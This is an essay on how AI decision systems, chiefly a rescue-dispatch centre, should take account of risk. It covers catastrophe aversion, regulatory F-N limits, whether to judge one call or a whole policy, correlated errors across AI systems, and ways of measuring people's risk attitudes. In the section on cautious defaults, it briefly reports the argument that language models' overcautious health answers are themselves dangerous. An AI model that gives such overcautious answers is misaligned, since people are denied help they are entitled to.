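A specifier who dislikes a pattern of risk should work out exactly what is wrong with it. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) uses the example of raw milk and eggs. One person in three dies on average, but the risk could take several forms. In a shared risk, there is a one-third chance that everyone dies. In a scattered risk, exactly one person dies, and each is equally likely to be the one. In a focused risk, one known person is certain to die.

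| What the specifier wants to avoid | Worst pattern | A score that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths at once | Shared | Expected square root of the number of survivors |
| Unequal chances | Focused | Sum of the square roots of each person's chance of survival |
| Unequal outcomes | Scattered and focused, equally | Fleurbaey's expected equivalent |
| Individuals having to gamble | Shared and scattered, equally | Sum of each person's squared chance of survival |

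The last concern looks absurd here, since it favours killing one known person over giving everyone the same risk, but Bovens says it can make sense elsewhere. For example, a reliable admissions test fixes each candidate's result in advance, which is better than leaving it to chance. He also thinks that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the bad outcome is death, and that avoiding inequality may matter more when it is a ruinous medical bill.

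The objective in the second row lets a rescue centre value equal chances without taking any attitude to catastrophe. It scores the coin toss for Ann and Bob at 1.41 and choosing Bob at 1, and it favours the divers. It also has the weakness Fleurbaey identified, since it can rank an option higher even when that option turns out worse whatever happens.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

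Safety regulators in several European countries limit how often large accidents may happen. Let F(n) be the expected number of accidents a year that kill n or more people. The regulator requires F(n) to be at most L/n^α for every n. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. The following limits both allow one fatal accident every 100 years.

| Accidents that kill at least | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
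|---|---|---|
| 1 person | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 10 people | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 people | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is constant along a line with a slope of −1. A site where the only possible accident kills n people is then allowed to cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, whatever n is. At a slope of −2, it is allowed to cause only 0.01/n deaths a year, so the regulator treats one accident with 100 deaths as severely as 10,000 accidents with one death each. Rheinberger and Treich classify any slope steeper than −1 as catastrophe averse, although most of the surveys they review suggest that the public doesn't share this attitude.

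Regulators may also cap the risk to each individual, which promotes equal chances. They discard any option that breaks a limit and compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Keeney's conflict can still arise among the remaining options. It can also rule out every option, if the only way to meet one limit is to break the other.

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that these limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Whether a site passes depends only on the point where F(n) comes closest to the line or goes furthest over it. Suppose one site lies exactly on the −1 line for every accident size up to 100 deaths and can't have a larger accident. It passes, with expected deaths of F(1) + F(2) + … + F(100), or 0.01 × (1 + ½ + … + 1/100) = 0.052 a year. Another site, where the only possible accident kills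 ten people once in 900 years, fails even though its expected deaths are 0.011 a year, about a fifth as many.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with a limit of 1/n a year on accidents that kill at least n people. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people, and another has 0.01 a year that kill 100, so each is exactly at its limit. Together they should be exactly at the combined limit of 2/n. But accidents that kill at least ten people now happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill 100 happen 0.01 times against 0.02, so the combined system reaches at most 55% of its limit. An operator could merge two sites on paper and gain permission to make both more dangerous. The same could happen with a fleet of autonomous vehicles if the regulator let the company choose whether to report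 by city or as a whole.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. The regulator gives each accident size a harm score, multiplies it by the frequency of such accidents and adds up the results. If the harm score is the number of deaths squared, the two systems score 0.1 × 10² = 10 and 0.01 × 100² = 100, for a total of 110 however the operator groups them. This removes the inconsistency, but squaring the deaths brings back Keeney's problem, because the regulator would prefer Ann's certain death to independent 50% risks for Ann and Bob.

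## One decision or a policy for thousands of decisions

A human dispatcher may face a choice like the one between the two accidents once in a career, but a company that writes dispatch software makes that choice for every centre that installs it. Thoma argues that caution can be reasonable for the dispatcher and unreasonable for the company, so someone has to decide whether the software should be designed from the dispatcher's perspective or the company's.

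### The moral proxy problem

Thoma assumes that systems like the rescue centre's can't bear moral responsibility. They act as moral proxies, making decisions on behalf of some human agent. This could be a low-level agent, such as the dispatcher whom the software replaces or the local authority that runs the centre, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control what many systems do at once. The moral proxy problem is to decide which kind of agent a system acts for.

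Her argument that the answer matters for risk has four steps.

1. A proxy should choose as the person it acts for would choose on reflection, and that includes their attitude to risk.
2. A dispatcher faces one call. Choosing Accident 1 is then neither irrational nor immoral, so a dispatcher's proxy must be able to choose it.
3. A designer faces all the calls together. If the calls are independent and there are enough of them, always choosing Accident 2 almost certainly saves more people, and refusing to do so is unreasonably cautious.
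4. The centre can't follow both recommendations on the same call, so someone has to settle whose proxy it is.

Neither the dispatcher nor the designer is inconsistent, because they face different choices. The designer can't persuade the dispatcher by citing the benefits of coordination. Among self-driving cars, a shared driving style might reduce traffic jams, and every driver would gain. But other centres' choices don't affect the odds at these two accidents, so a cautious dispatcher who took the gamble to follow a common rule would get no coordination benefit in return.

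Sharing control between a dispatcher and a designer doesn't solve the problem either. Thoma points out that the two can't negotiate until they agree whether they are discussing one call or all of them. Designers who keep the usual risk-neutral default have in effect sided with the high-level agents, who consider all the calls together.

### From one call to a hundred

Suppose there are 100 independent calls with the odds of the original case, and the centre must treat them all alike. Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people, while always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average. The second policy saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%, well below Thoma's figure of less than 0.5%.

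| Number of calls | Saved by always choosing Accident 1 | Average saved by always choosing Accident 2 | Chance that Accident 2 saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

The chance falls because the gamble's average lead grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After n calls, the average lead is n/2 lives and the standard deviation is 1.5√n. Thoma gets a similar result for a self-driving car that must choose a lane.

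The result depends heavily on how good the gamble is. In Thoma's 34% variant, the gamble saves only two more people on average over 100 calls, and it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer. Reducing that chance to 0.5% would take more than 30,000 calls. This is a problem for the argument, because Thoma offers the variant to readers who don't yet find the dispatcher's caution reasonable. A company that sells software to a few counties may never have enough such calls to be nearly certain that the gamble saves more people.

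How often the choice recurs matters more than whether a designer or a low-level agent makes it. Thoma accepts that a low-level agent who faces a risky choice very often may have the same reason as a designer to be risk neutral. Conversely, a designer who builds a system for one remote centre and expects two such calls in its lifetime faces a 25% chance that gambling on both will save fewer people than not gambling.

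### Samuelson's repeated bet

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused it but said he would accept 100 such bets. *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (Stefánsson 2020) puts the risk of an overall loss on the 100 bets at about 0.04%. The rescue case has the same structure as the single bet, because going to Accident 2 instead of Accident 1 either gains two lives or loses one.

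Benartzi and Thaler report in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999) that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it when shown the distribution of total winnings. Surveys of dispatchers about a policy should therefore show them the likely totals across all calls as well as the odds on each one.

Samuelson proved that his colleague's preferences conflict with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever the first 99 bets have produced, he would refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

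A centre with exponential utility behaves exactly this way, because the number of people it has already saved doesn't affect its attitude to the next gamble. At k = 1, the gamble at Accident 2 has an expected score of 0.5(1 − e⁻³) = 0.475, the same as saving 0.645 lives for certain. If the calls are independent, these equivalents add up, so the centre values 100 gambles at 64.5 lives. It would rather save 65 people for certain than follow a policy that saves 150 on average and almost never fewer than 100. A regulator is unlikely to accept that. The centre refuses any number of gambles whenever k is above the switching point of 0.481, and so does a centre with any other curve that is always at least that cautious.

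Other risk-averse formulas give different answers for one call and for several. If the centre maximises the expected square root of the total number saved, it refuses one gamble but accepts two, which score 1.48 against 1.41 for two certain rescues. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values one gamble at 0.75 lives, three at 3.09 and a hundred at about 141.5, compared with 1, 3 and 100 for certain rescues, so the centre gambles if it considers three or more calls together.

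In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Thoma uses this result against Buchak. Buchak's rule gives people who take account of all their future choices nearly the same advice as a risk-neutral rule, at least when the stakes are small. How much a single gamble adds to the total score also depends on the other gambles taken. A gamble that scores 0.75 alone adds 1.46 to the score of a centre that is already committed to 100 more.

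Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that this argument does not apply to many real choices. He proves that Buchak's rule, with a continuous risk function, eventually favours the option with the higher expected value, but this may take more repetitions than any actual chooser will face. In his example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. A donor who maximises the expected square root of the number cured prefers the gamble only if the choice is repeated more than 2,500 times. Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². That seems to be a mistake, since 11 gambles have only about a 10% chance of curing anybody, and the rule values them at 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for the certain option. The correct figure is roughly 320,000, which strengthens his point.

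He adds that a long series of small choices doesn't offset the risk of a very large one. Suppose the centre gambles on 100 ordinary calls and must also respond to a flood, where it can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 3,000. With r(p) = p², its total score is 1,142 if it chooses the certain rescue and 896 if it gambles, so the designer can't use the routine calls to justify gambling in the flood.

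Stefánsson raises a difficulty for people who would rather take all 100 bets than none, but are offered them one at a time. They can't make their future choices in advance, and at each bet they prefer to refuse, whatever they expect to do later. So they refuse all 100, which they like less than taking them all. Stefánsson compares this to a tragedy of the commons between a person's successive selves.

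A designer can avoid the tragedy by fixing the policy before the first call, but only if the software applies its curve to the total number saved. Suppose the centre instead takes the square root of the number saved on each call and adds up the results. Over 100 calls, gambling scores 87 and the certain rescues score 100. If the centre takes the square root of the total, gambling scores 12.2 and the certain rescues score 10. The two methods use the same curve but favour opposite policies, and a programmer could easily choose between them without realising that the choice was about risk.

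### Arguments for each level

One argument for the low level is about responsibility. If the law or public opinion blames the dispatcher for what the centre does, it seems unfair to make the centre follow a policy that only makes sense across thousands of calls the dispatcher will never see. Thoma adds that users are closer to the harm, because they decide to switch the system on, may watch people die, and have to live with the memory.

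It also seems unfair to blame the designer for the total number of deaths if dispatchers get the cautious centres they want and more people die overall. Many writers on AI ethics prefer to share responsibility between users and designers. Clatterbuck and colleagues support this with the example of a Google self-driving car that hit a bus in 2016. The passenger could not supervise the car, while Google monitored and updated it, so it made sense to hold Google at least partly responsible. Thoma's problem makes responsibility harder to share, because each party can complain that the system followed a policy justified only from the other's position.

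Luck gives a reason to look beyond the individual decision. Two authorities might install identical software, and only one might ever face a terrible choice. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue, for self-driving cars, that holding only the unlucky users responsible is unfair, so all users of a system should share the burden. Thoma notes that making the manufacturer responsible would also solve the problem.

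Thoma thinks a more promising argument is liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and large companies shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people do disagree about risk, and designers could respect this by letting each user decide, for instance through adjustable settings. A related argument is that designers act paternalistically if they impose an attitude to risk. In an earlier talk, Thoma rejects this argument as circular, because imposing a choice on users is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make.

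The same question arises for the argument from neutrality when the user isn't the one at risk. A dispatcher who sends the team to Accident 1 is applying a personal taste for certainty to four strangers, which lowers their average chance of survival from 37.5% to 25%. Neutrality between dispatchers is a weak reason to give the public the lower chance, though neutrality is a better reason to follow a patient's risk attitude when she chooses a treatment for herself.

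The main argument for the high level is that designers face the compound choice. To build a cautious centre, they would have to ignore that their decision will almost certainly save fewer lives in total. The argument seems decisive when the calls are numerous, independent and favourable enough, but it leaves out the claims of individuals. Over 100 calls, a risk-neutral policy abandons 100 people whom a cautious policy would certainly have saved, and anyone who thought the lone victim had the strongest claim on one call will think so on all of them.

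High-level control also shifts power, and Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies will in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they may have no such control over a software company and may not be able to find out why its system acted as it did.

### When the calls share an error

Thoma assumes that the calls are independent. In practice, a single program may estimate the chance of success at every centre, and if it is wrong at one centre, it may be wrong at all of them.

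Suppose the success rate at Accident 2 is unknown but the same for all 100 calls, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Every number of successes from 0 to 100 is then equally likely. Gambling saves fewer than 100 people in 34 of those 101 cases, so it does worse about a third of the time, although it still saves 150 on average. The table compares this with narrower ranges for the shared rate.

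| True success rate at Accident 2 | Chance of doing worse over 10 calls | Over 100 calls | Over a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 17% | 0.04% | Close to 0% |
| One shared rate between 40% and 60% | 19% | 1% | Close to 0% |
| One shared rate between 25% and 75% | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| One shared rate between 0% and 100% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Repetition averages out luck on individual calls but not a mistake common to all of them. The remaining risk depends on the probability that the true rate is below one third, the risk-neutral switching point. If the designer is sure the rate is above one third, the gamble is almost certain to come out ahead over enough calls.

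With the widest range, Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values the 100 gambles at 99.5 lives, compared with 141.5 when the rate is exactly 50%. A designer with that attitude would therefore choose Accident 1 every time, even when judging the policy as a whole. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality works only if the gambles are independent, or nearly so, and the designer judges the policy as a whole.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives a formula for the effect on the spread. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total over N calls is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent calls. With the widest range, ρ is one third, so the variance for 100 calls is 34 times as large and the standard deviation rises from 15 lives to about 87. Even at ρ = 0.01, the variance about doubles over 100 calls and is about 100 times as large over 10,000. At that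 correlation, the average number saved per call is no more predictable than it would be with 100 independent calls, however many calls there are.

The paper derives the formula to explain why language-model agents that shared a limited resource overloaded it more often than agents choosing independently at random. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect such correlations elsewhere. Only a few developers can afford to build the most advanced models, so many systems will probably run on similar ones and have the same biases and ways of failing.

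Buying software from several suppliers may not do much to prevent correlated failures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Trading differs greatly from dispatching rescue teams, so the finding doesn't show how correlated rescue centres would be. But it suggests that a regulator should measure the correlation rather than assume that software from different suppliers fails independently.

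Insurers face the same problem and call it accumulation risk, the possibility that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers this risk from AI low for now, or manageable by excluding some losses from cover, but expects that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

A designer can limit the damage by recording how often rescues succeed and changing the policy if the rate is too low. In the case with the widest range, a centre that knew the true rate from the start and always chose the better accident to respond to would save about 167 people on average over 100 calls. A centre that has to learn the rate from its own results would save fewer, but it could stop taking the risky option before the 100 calls were over if too many rescues failed.

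### The moral prior problem

Some critics of automated ethics draw a more sceptical lesson from Thoma's case. They simulated 10,000 sequences of calls for each of many combinations of odds, victims and sequence lengths. Their imaginary centre always chose Accident 2 if fewer than 0.5% of the sequences turned out worse than the certain rescues. Its choice therefore depended on the 0.5% limit, the expected number of calls and how the programmer had represented uncertainty. The critics call this the moral prior problem, because beliefs and technical decisions from outside the ethical theory determine what the system does.

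In one of their best examples, a programmer who doesn't know the success rate has the software pick a random range and then a random rate within it. The rate averages 62.5% if the code picks the lower end first, anywhere from 0 to 100%, and then an upper end above it. It averages 37.5% if the code picks the upper end first and then a lower end below it. With two people at Accident 2, the expected number saved is 1.25 in the first version and 0.75 in the second, so the order of two lines of code determines where the team goes.

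Such decisions seem to be claims about the world that the programmer didn't notice making, not the value-neutral choices the critics describe. The order in which a program picks two numbers doesn't make real rescue attempts succeed 62.5% of the time, and records of past rescues could show which version of the program has more accurate odds. Human dispatchers also have to estimate the odds, because an ethical theory doesn't supply them.

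The simulations also depend on a limit on the chance of doing worse, which a risk-neutral centre wouldn't use. If the limit is 0.5%, a designer who expects ten calls must choose Accident 1, and one who expects 100 must choose Accident 2. A risk-neutral centre that could save x people with probability p would gamble whenever px is greater than 1, regardless of the number of calls.

Two further examples are meant to show that even this simple rule goes wrong. In the first, the centre can either save one person for certain or take a 5% chance of saving 30 people on a bus. Over 1,125 such calls, always choosing the bus has only about a 0.3% chance of saving fewer people than always saving the single person. In the second, the alternative is a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people on an underground train, and the chance of saving fewer people over 550 calls is about 0.4%. Under the rule, the centre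 would always leave the single person to die, even though it was 95% or 99% sure that the other rescue would fail. The critics conclude that the probability of success becomes irrelevant in the long run.

That conclusion is wrong, because the rule still depends on whether p exceeds 1/x. For the bus, the rule favours the gamble only if the chance of success is above 3.3%. If the chance were 3% instead of 5%, the gamble would save 0.9 people on average, and the centre would go to the single person however many calls it expected. The critics are right that the required probability falls as the number of people rises, to 0.1% for the train. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether one accepts adding up lives.

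But the long-run defence of these gambles is weaker than the simulations make it appear. A city that had a disaster with 1,000 people on a train every ten years would need 5,500 years to have 550 of these disasters. The number of bus accidents comes from a guess that 0.05% of Canada's 150,000 injury accidents a year would force such a choice, extended to five years and three countries. It also assumes that each accident involves 30 people. For a single train disaster, the designer can't promise that the gamble will almost certainly pay off, and has to defend leaving someone to die for a 1% chance of success solely by the expected number of lives saved.

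The estimates also become harder to trust as the numbers grow. For the train, a success rate of 0.05% means the gamble saves half a person on average, and a rate of 0.15% means it saves one and a half. No rescue service has records of enough train disasters to tell those rates apart. If the software gets the estimate wrong, every centre that uses it will make the same mistake.

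## Deciding whose attitude to risk the system follows

After deciding whether to judge one call or a whole policy, the specifier still has to decide how cautious the rescue centre should be. The people with a stake in its decisions differ about risk, so the specifier has to choose whose attitude to follow and then find out what that attitude is.

| Whose attitude | In the rescue case | Reason to follow it | Difficulty |
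|---|---|---|---|
| User | The dispatcher on duty | Has to live with the result | Other people bear the risk |
| Operator | The authority that runs the centre | Answers for all its calls | May fear lawsuits more than deaths |
| Regulator | A national safety agency | Answers to elected politicians | Imposes one answer where reasonable people disagree |
| General public | Everyone who may need rescuing | Pays for the service and depends on it | Has no single attitude |
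| People at risk | The four victims | The lives are theirs | They want the team in different places |

The centre can't decide where to send the team by following the victims' attitudes to risk, because even the most cautious victim, like the divers in the flooded cave, wants the best chance of living. So the person at Accident 1 wants the team there, and the three at Accident 2 want it with them. A victim's own attitude does matter when outcomes come in degrees, as in a case from Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. A bystander finds an unconscious person who has swallowed poison, and can give an antidote that adds nine years of life for certain or one with a 90% chance of adding ten.

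### Representatives and tools

In their 2024 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer represents a client, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a product for getting good results. Its developer sets the attitude to risk or lets the user choose among a few versions with published track records.

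Which model fits depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her adviser made an extremely risky bet with her pension and won. If she cares only about the money, she has lost nothing, and a tool would suit her. If she minds the gamble itself, the adviser has taken something from her even though she is richer, and she needs a proxy.

A developer could also choose one of several arrangements in between, such as a proxy that refuses reckless settings, or a system that starts out risk neutral and moves part of the way towards its user's attitude to risk. Pension companies already sell something like the tool. One cautious portfolio in the report would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. The aggressive version would have reached about $892,000, but its maximum loss was 44%.

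Proxies copy bad attitudes to risk as well as good ones. Some drivers like to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, and other road users wouldn't want a car to learn this from them. Proxies also need a lot of personal information. *Position* (2025), a paper on health advice from language models, rejects personalised caution partly because people would have to hand over details of their mental health, finances and criminal records.

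Tools have a different problem because only the buyer chooses from the menu of risk attitudes. This is fine for pensions, but the four accident victims had no say in the choice. Even so, the tool seems the better model for a rescue centre, because the dispatcher isn't a client whose own interests are at stake.

### Matching the decision-maker

Paté-Cornell argues that a system's attitude to risk has to match that of whoever makes the decision, so the designer needs to know that person's attitude and be able to change the system's. She measures risk attitude as −U″(x)/U′(x), which is how sharply the utility curve bends at x compared with how steeply it rises. If n is the number of people the team saves, this measure is always k for the exponential score 1 − e^(−kn). For the power score n^a it is (1 − a)/n, which falls as n rises, so a setting such as 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing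 which curve it belongs to.

Her best example is a woman whose mammogram and needle biopsy had found almost nothing wrong, though the image was still slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The woman considered her medical history and the risk of infection, got a second opinion and declined. She was still free of cancer 25 years later.

The good outcome is only weak evidence that the system was too cautious, because if the risk was small, she would probably have stayed healthy. She also knew things about herself that the system didn't, so part of the disagreement was about the facts. But it was her body, which is a strong reason to follow her attitude to risk.

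That reason no longer applies when the decision-maker isn't the person at risk. In another of Paté-Cornell's examples, a military commander must decide how quickly to respond to a drone attack. Matching the system to the commander's attitude to risk doesn't help civilians who would have chosen differently. Attitudes also change over time. Paté-Cornell notes that a skipper's can change when rivals do unexpectedly well in a race. Similarly, a dispatcher might be more cautious after a failed rescue, and it is hard to see why the next caller's chances should depend on the dispatcher's last case.

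### Letting users set the risk

In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for self-driving cars, which would let passengers choose how the car weighs their safety against other people's. Thoma argues that if designers offer settings like this because reasonable people disagree about ethics, they should offer risk settings too. A risk setting would be separate from the ethical knob because it would control how much weight the car gives to certainty, not whose harm matters most.

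Paté-Cornell also imagines a knob for setting a car's risk aversion, but sees a liability problem if the car crashes while set to high risk. A passenger who worries about this may choose the setting that is easiest to defend in court instead of the one that reflects their own attitude to risk.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller make a stronger objection to adjustable ethics. Suppose a selfish setting cuts a passenger's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds three in a million, in total, to other people's risks. Every passenger gains by choosing it, but if they all do, each one's yearly risk rises by two in a million on average, so they would all prefer a rule that bans the setting.

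This argument doesn't apply to independent rescue calls, but letting dispatchers adjust the system's attitude to risk would still make victims' chances depend on who was on duty. If the system needs a risk setting, the authority should choose it and publish it.

### Caution as the default

Buchak proposes that when nobody knows the affected person's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but wouldn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. "Within reason" excludes extreme attitudes, such as that of someone who never leaves home for fear of an accident. For groups, she concludes that we should defer to the most cautious reasonable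 member.

The rule is appealing for a single patient who can't speak. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that it treats a loss as worse than a missed gain without saying why. A client whose adviser is too cautious also has a complaint, since he has lost a chance of something he wanted. They compare the choice to picking between a medical test that gives more false alarms and one that misses more cases, where the better test depends on how much harm each mistake does. *Position* similarly argues that language models' overcautious answers to health questions are themselves dangerous.

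The rule could make the rescue centre save far fewer lives on average. Suppose reasonable people differ on how high the chance of success must be before they would switch to Accident 2, with thresholds ranging from 33% to 90%. The centre must then follow the person who switches at 90%. If the chance is 89%, it goes to Accident 1 and saves 1.67 fewer lives on average, even if almost everybody would have gone to Accident 2.

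The rule can also lead to a choice that nobody it is meant to protect wants, as when a cautious centre overruled three divers who all wanted the pump. Buchak uses a related idea to argue that society should give extra weight to its worst-off members, because people who didn't know their own place in society ought to choose cautiously. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that her approach recommends some choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals, and others that are sure to give a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects one of her premises, that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Neither objection applies to the carpool case, so the default is still reasonable for one person whose attitude is unknown.

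### Finding out what someone's attitude is

In a standard gamble, people choose between a certain outcome and a risky one, and the interviewer changes the odds until they can't choose between the two. A price list speeds this up by putting the whole series of choices on one page. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer and a riskier money lottery, with better odds on each line. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Between 56% and 81% of people were risk averse, depending on the version of the experiment.

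A price list for dispatchers could offer a choice on each line between one certain rescue and a chance of saving three, with the chance rising from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. If a dispatcher takes the certain rescue at 50% and the gamble at 60%, the switching point is between the two, so the exponent of a power score is between 0.46 and 0.63.

In a paired gamble, both options are risky. Rheinberger and Treich describe two studies that used a version called the gamble-tradeoff method, in which each answer becomes part of the next question. For example:

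1. Option A has a 50% chance of nine deaths and otherwise one death. Option B has a 50% chance of x deaths and otherwise none. Suppose someone finds them equally bad when x is 16.
2. The interviewer replaces the nine deaths in option A with 16 and asks again. This time the answer is 25.

The steps from 9 to 16 and from 16 to 25 must then be equally bad, because each offsets the same extra death. The square root of the number of deaths fits these answers, since the roots 3, 4 and 5 are equally spaced. The method's big advantage is that both options use the same 50% chance, so a person who gives that chance too much weight does so for both options. Its weakness is that a careless first answer distorts all the later ones.

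An interviewer can also ask people directly how willing they are to take risks. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues put this question to about 22,000 Germans and found that the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. But people who take risks in one part of life don't always take them in others. The correlations between willingness to take risks in areas such as health, driving and money were about 0.5.

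Finally, the designer can infer people's attitudes to risk from their past decisions. This avoids hypothetical questions, but dispatch records may leave out the options nobody took, and the decisions of a dispatcher who was following a protocol reflect the attitude built into the protocol rather than the dispatcher's own.

Methods of measuring risk attitudes don't agree well with each other. Holt and Laury found that changing the method can change which of two people appears more cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend sorting users into broad classes instead of estimating an exact number for each.

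### From a switching point to a parameter

Omar, the dispatcher who counts every life equally but dislikes gambling, is indifferent when the chance of saving three at Accident 2 is 60%. The power score fits this answer when 0.6 × 3^a = 1, so a = ln(1/0.6)/ln 3 = 0.46. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^c fits it when 3 × 0.6^c = 1, so c = 2.15. Other formulas fit his answer just as well, and only further questions can distinguish between them. The last three columns give the switching point that each fitted formula predicts.

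| Formula | Fitted parameter | One extra person saved in every outcome | Ten people at Accident 2 instead of three | Ten times as many people at both accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility | a = 0.46 | 42% | 34% | 60% |
| Exponential utility | k = 0.78 | 60% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| Buchak's rule | c = 2.15 | 60% | 34% | 60% |
| Tail average | Worst 60% of cases | 60% | 46% | 60% |

If a designer asked only the first question and happened to pick exponential utility, the centre would save ten people for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving 30. Omar may never have wanted that, and asking three more questions would have revealed the mistake.

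In practice, people's answers contradict each other. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are more likely to pick an option the further its score is ahead, and look for the parameter that makes the actual answers most probable. Christoph Rheinberger used this method on choices about road accidents and estimated that the harm people see in an accident grows with the number of deaths to the power 0.84, so that one accident with 100 deaths is about as bad as 48 accidents with one death each. If the team in the rescue case applies that score to the four people, it goes to Accident 2 whenever the chance of success is above 31%, which is slightly risk seeking.

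### Choices or instructions

Users can describe their attitude to risk to a language model in words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether this works as well as showing the model some of their choices. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs of money lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict what each person would pick in 13 new pairs.

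It got 74% right from the choices and 71% from the instructions. The gap is small, but two choices were enough to match the written instructions. The limitation seems to be how people write instructions, since instructions written by an AI in the same situation did about as well as the full set of choices.

About half of the participants did better with an agent based on their choices, and a quarter did better with one based on their instructions. When asked which agent should act for them, they picked the better one about as often as chance. This is a problem for any plan that lets users choose the method. The stakes were also only a few dollars, and people who can't explain their taste in lotteries may find it even harder to explain how they would trade lives.

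### What surveys about lives have found

Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. They use "catastrophe acceptance", the opposite of catastrophe aversion, to mean a preference for the risk whose possible death tolls vary more when the expected number of deaths is the same.

| Method | Acceptance | Aversion | Mixed |
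|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Paired gamble | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking or rating accidents | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeated choices between safety policies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of deaths and the odds, and at least 70% of people chose the gamble every time. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the opposite.

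The three results on the other side are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to save 99 others rather than give all 100 a 1% risk of death. When other researchers repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. Another result came from a survey of only 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety. The third was about nuclear power, which frightens people for reasons besides the number of deaths.

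Some of the 13 are weak too. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked how to divide a serum among 100 islanders. Everyone could get the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or the northerners could get it all, leaving them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Ten people die on average either way, and all but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. That counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the number of deaths slightly more variable, but the participants were surely thinking about fairness, since their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

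All these surveys are hypothetical, and few people have ever had to make decisions like these, so the answers might make people look bolder than they are. Holt and Laury found that people were more risk averse about money when the payments were real.

### How the question is worded

The best-known of the mixed results comes from Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, in which 600 people are at risk. Respondents chose between a programme with a certain outcome and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, 78% chose the other programme. The programmes are the same in both versions, so a designer could get either a risk-averse or a risk-seeking majority from the public by choosing the wording.

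The psychologist David Mandel replied that the descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and readers may take it to mean at least 200. On that reading, the certain programme saves more people on average than the gamble. Similarly, "400 people will die" can mean at least 400, which makes the certain programme worse than the gamble. A risk-neutral reader could therefore give both popular answers without being inconsistent.

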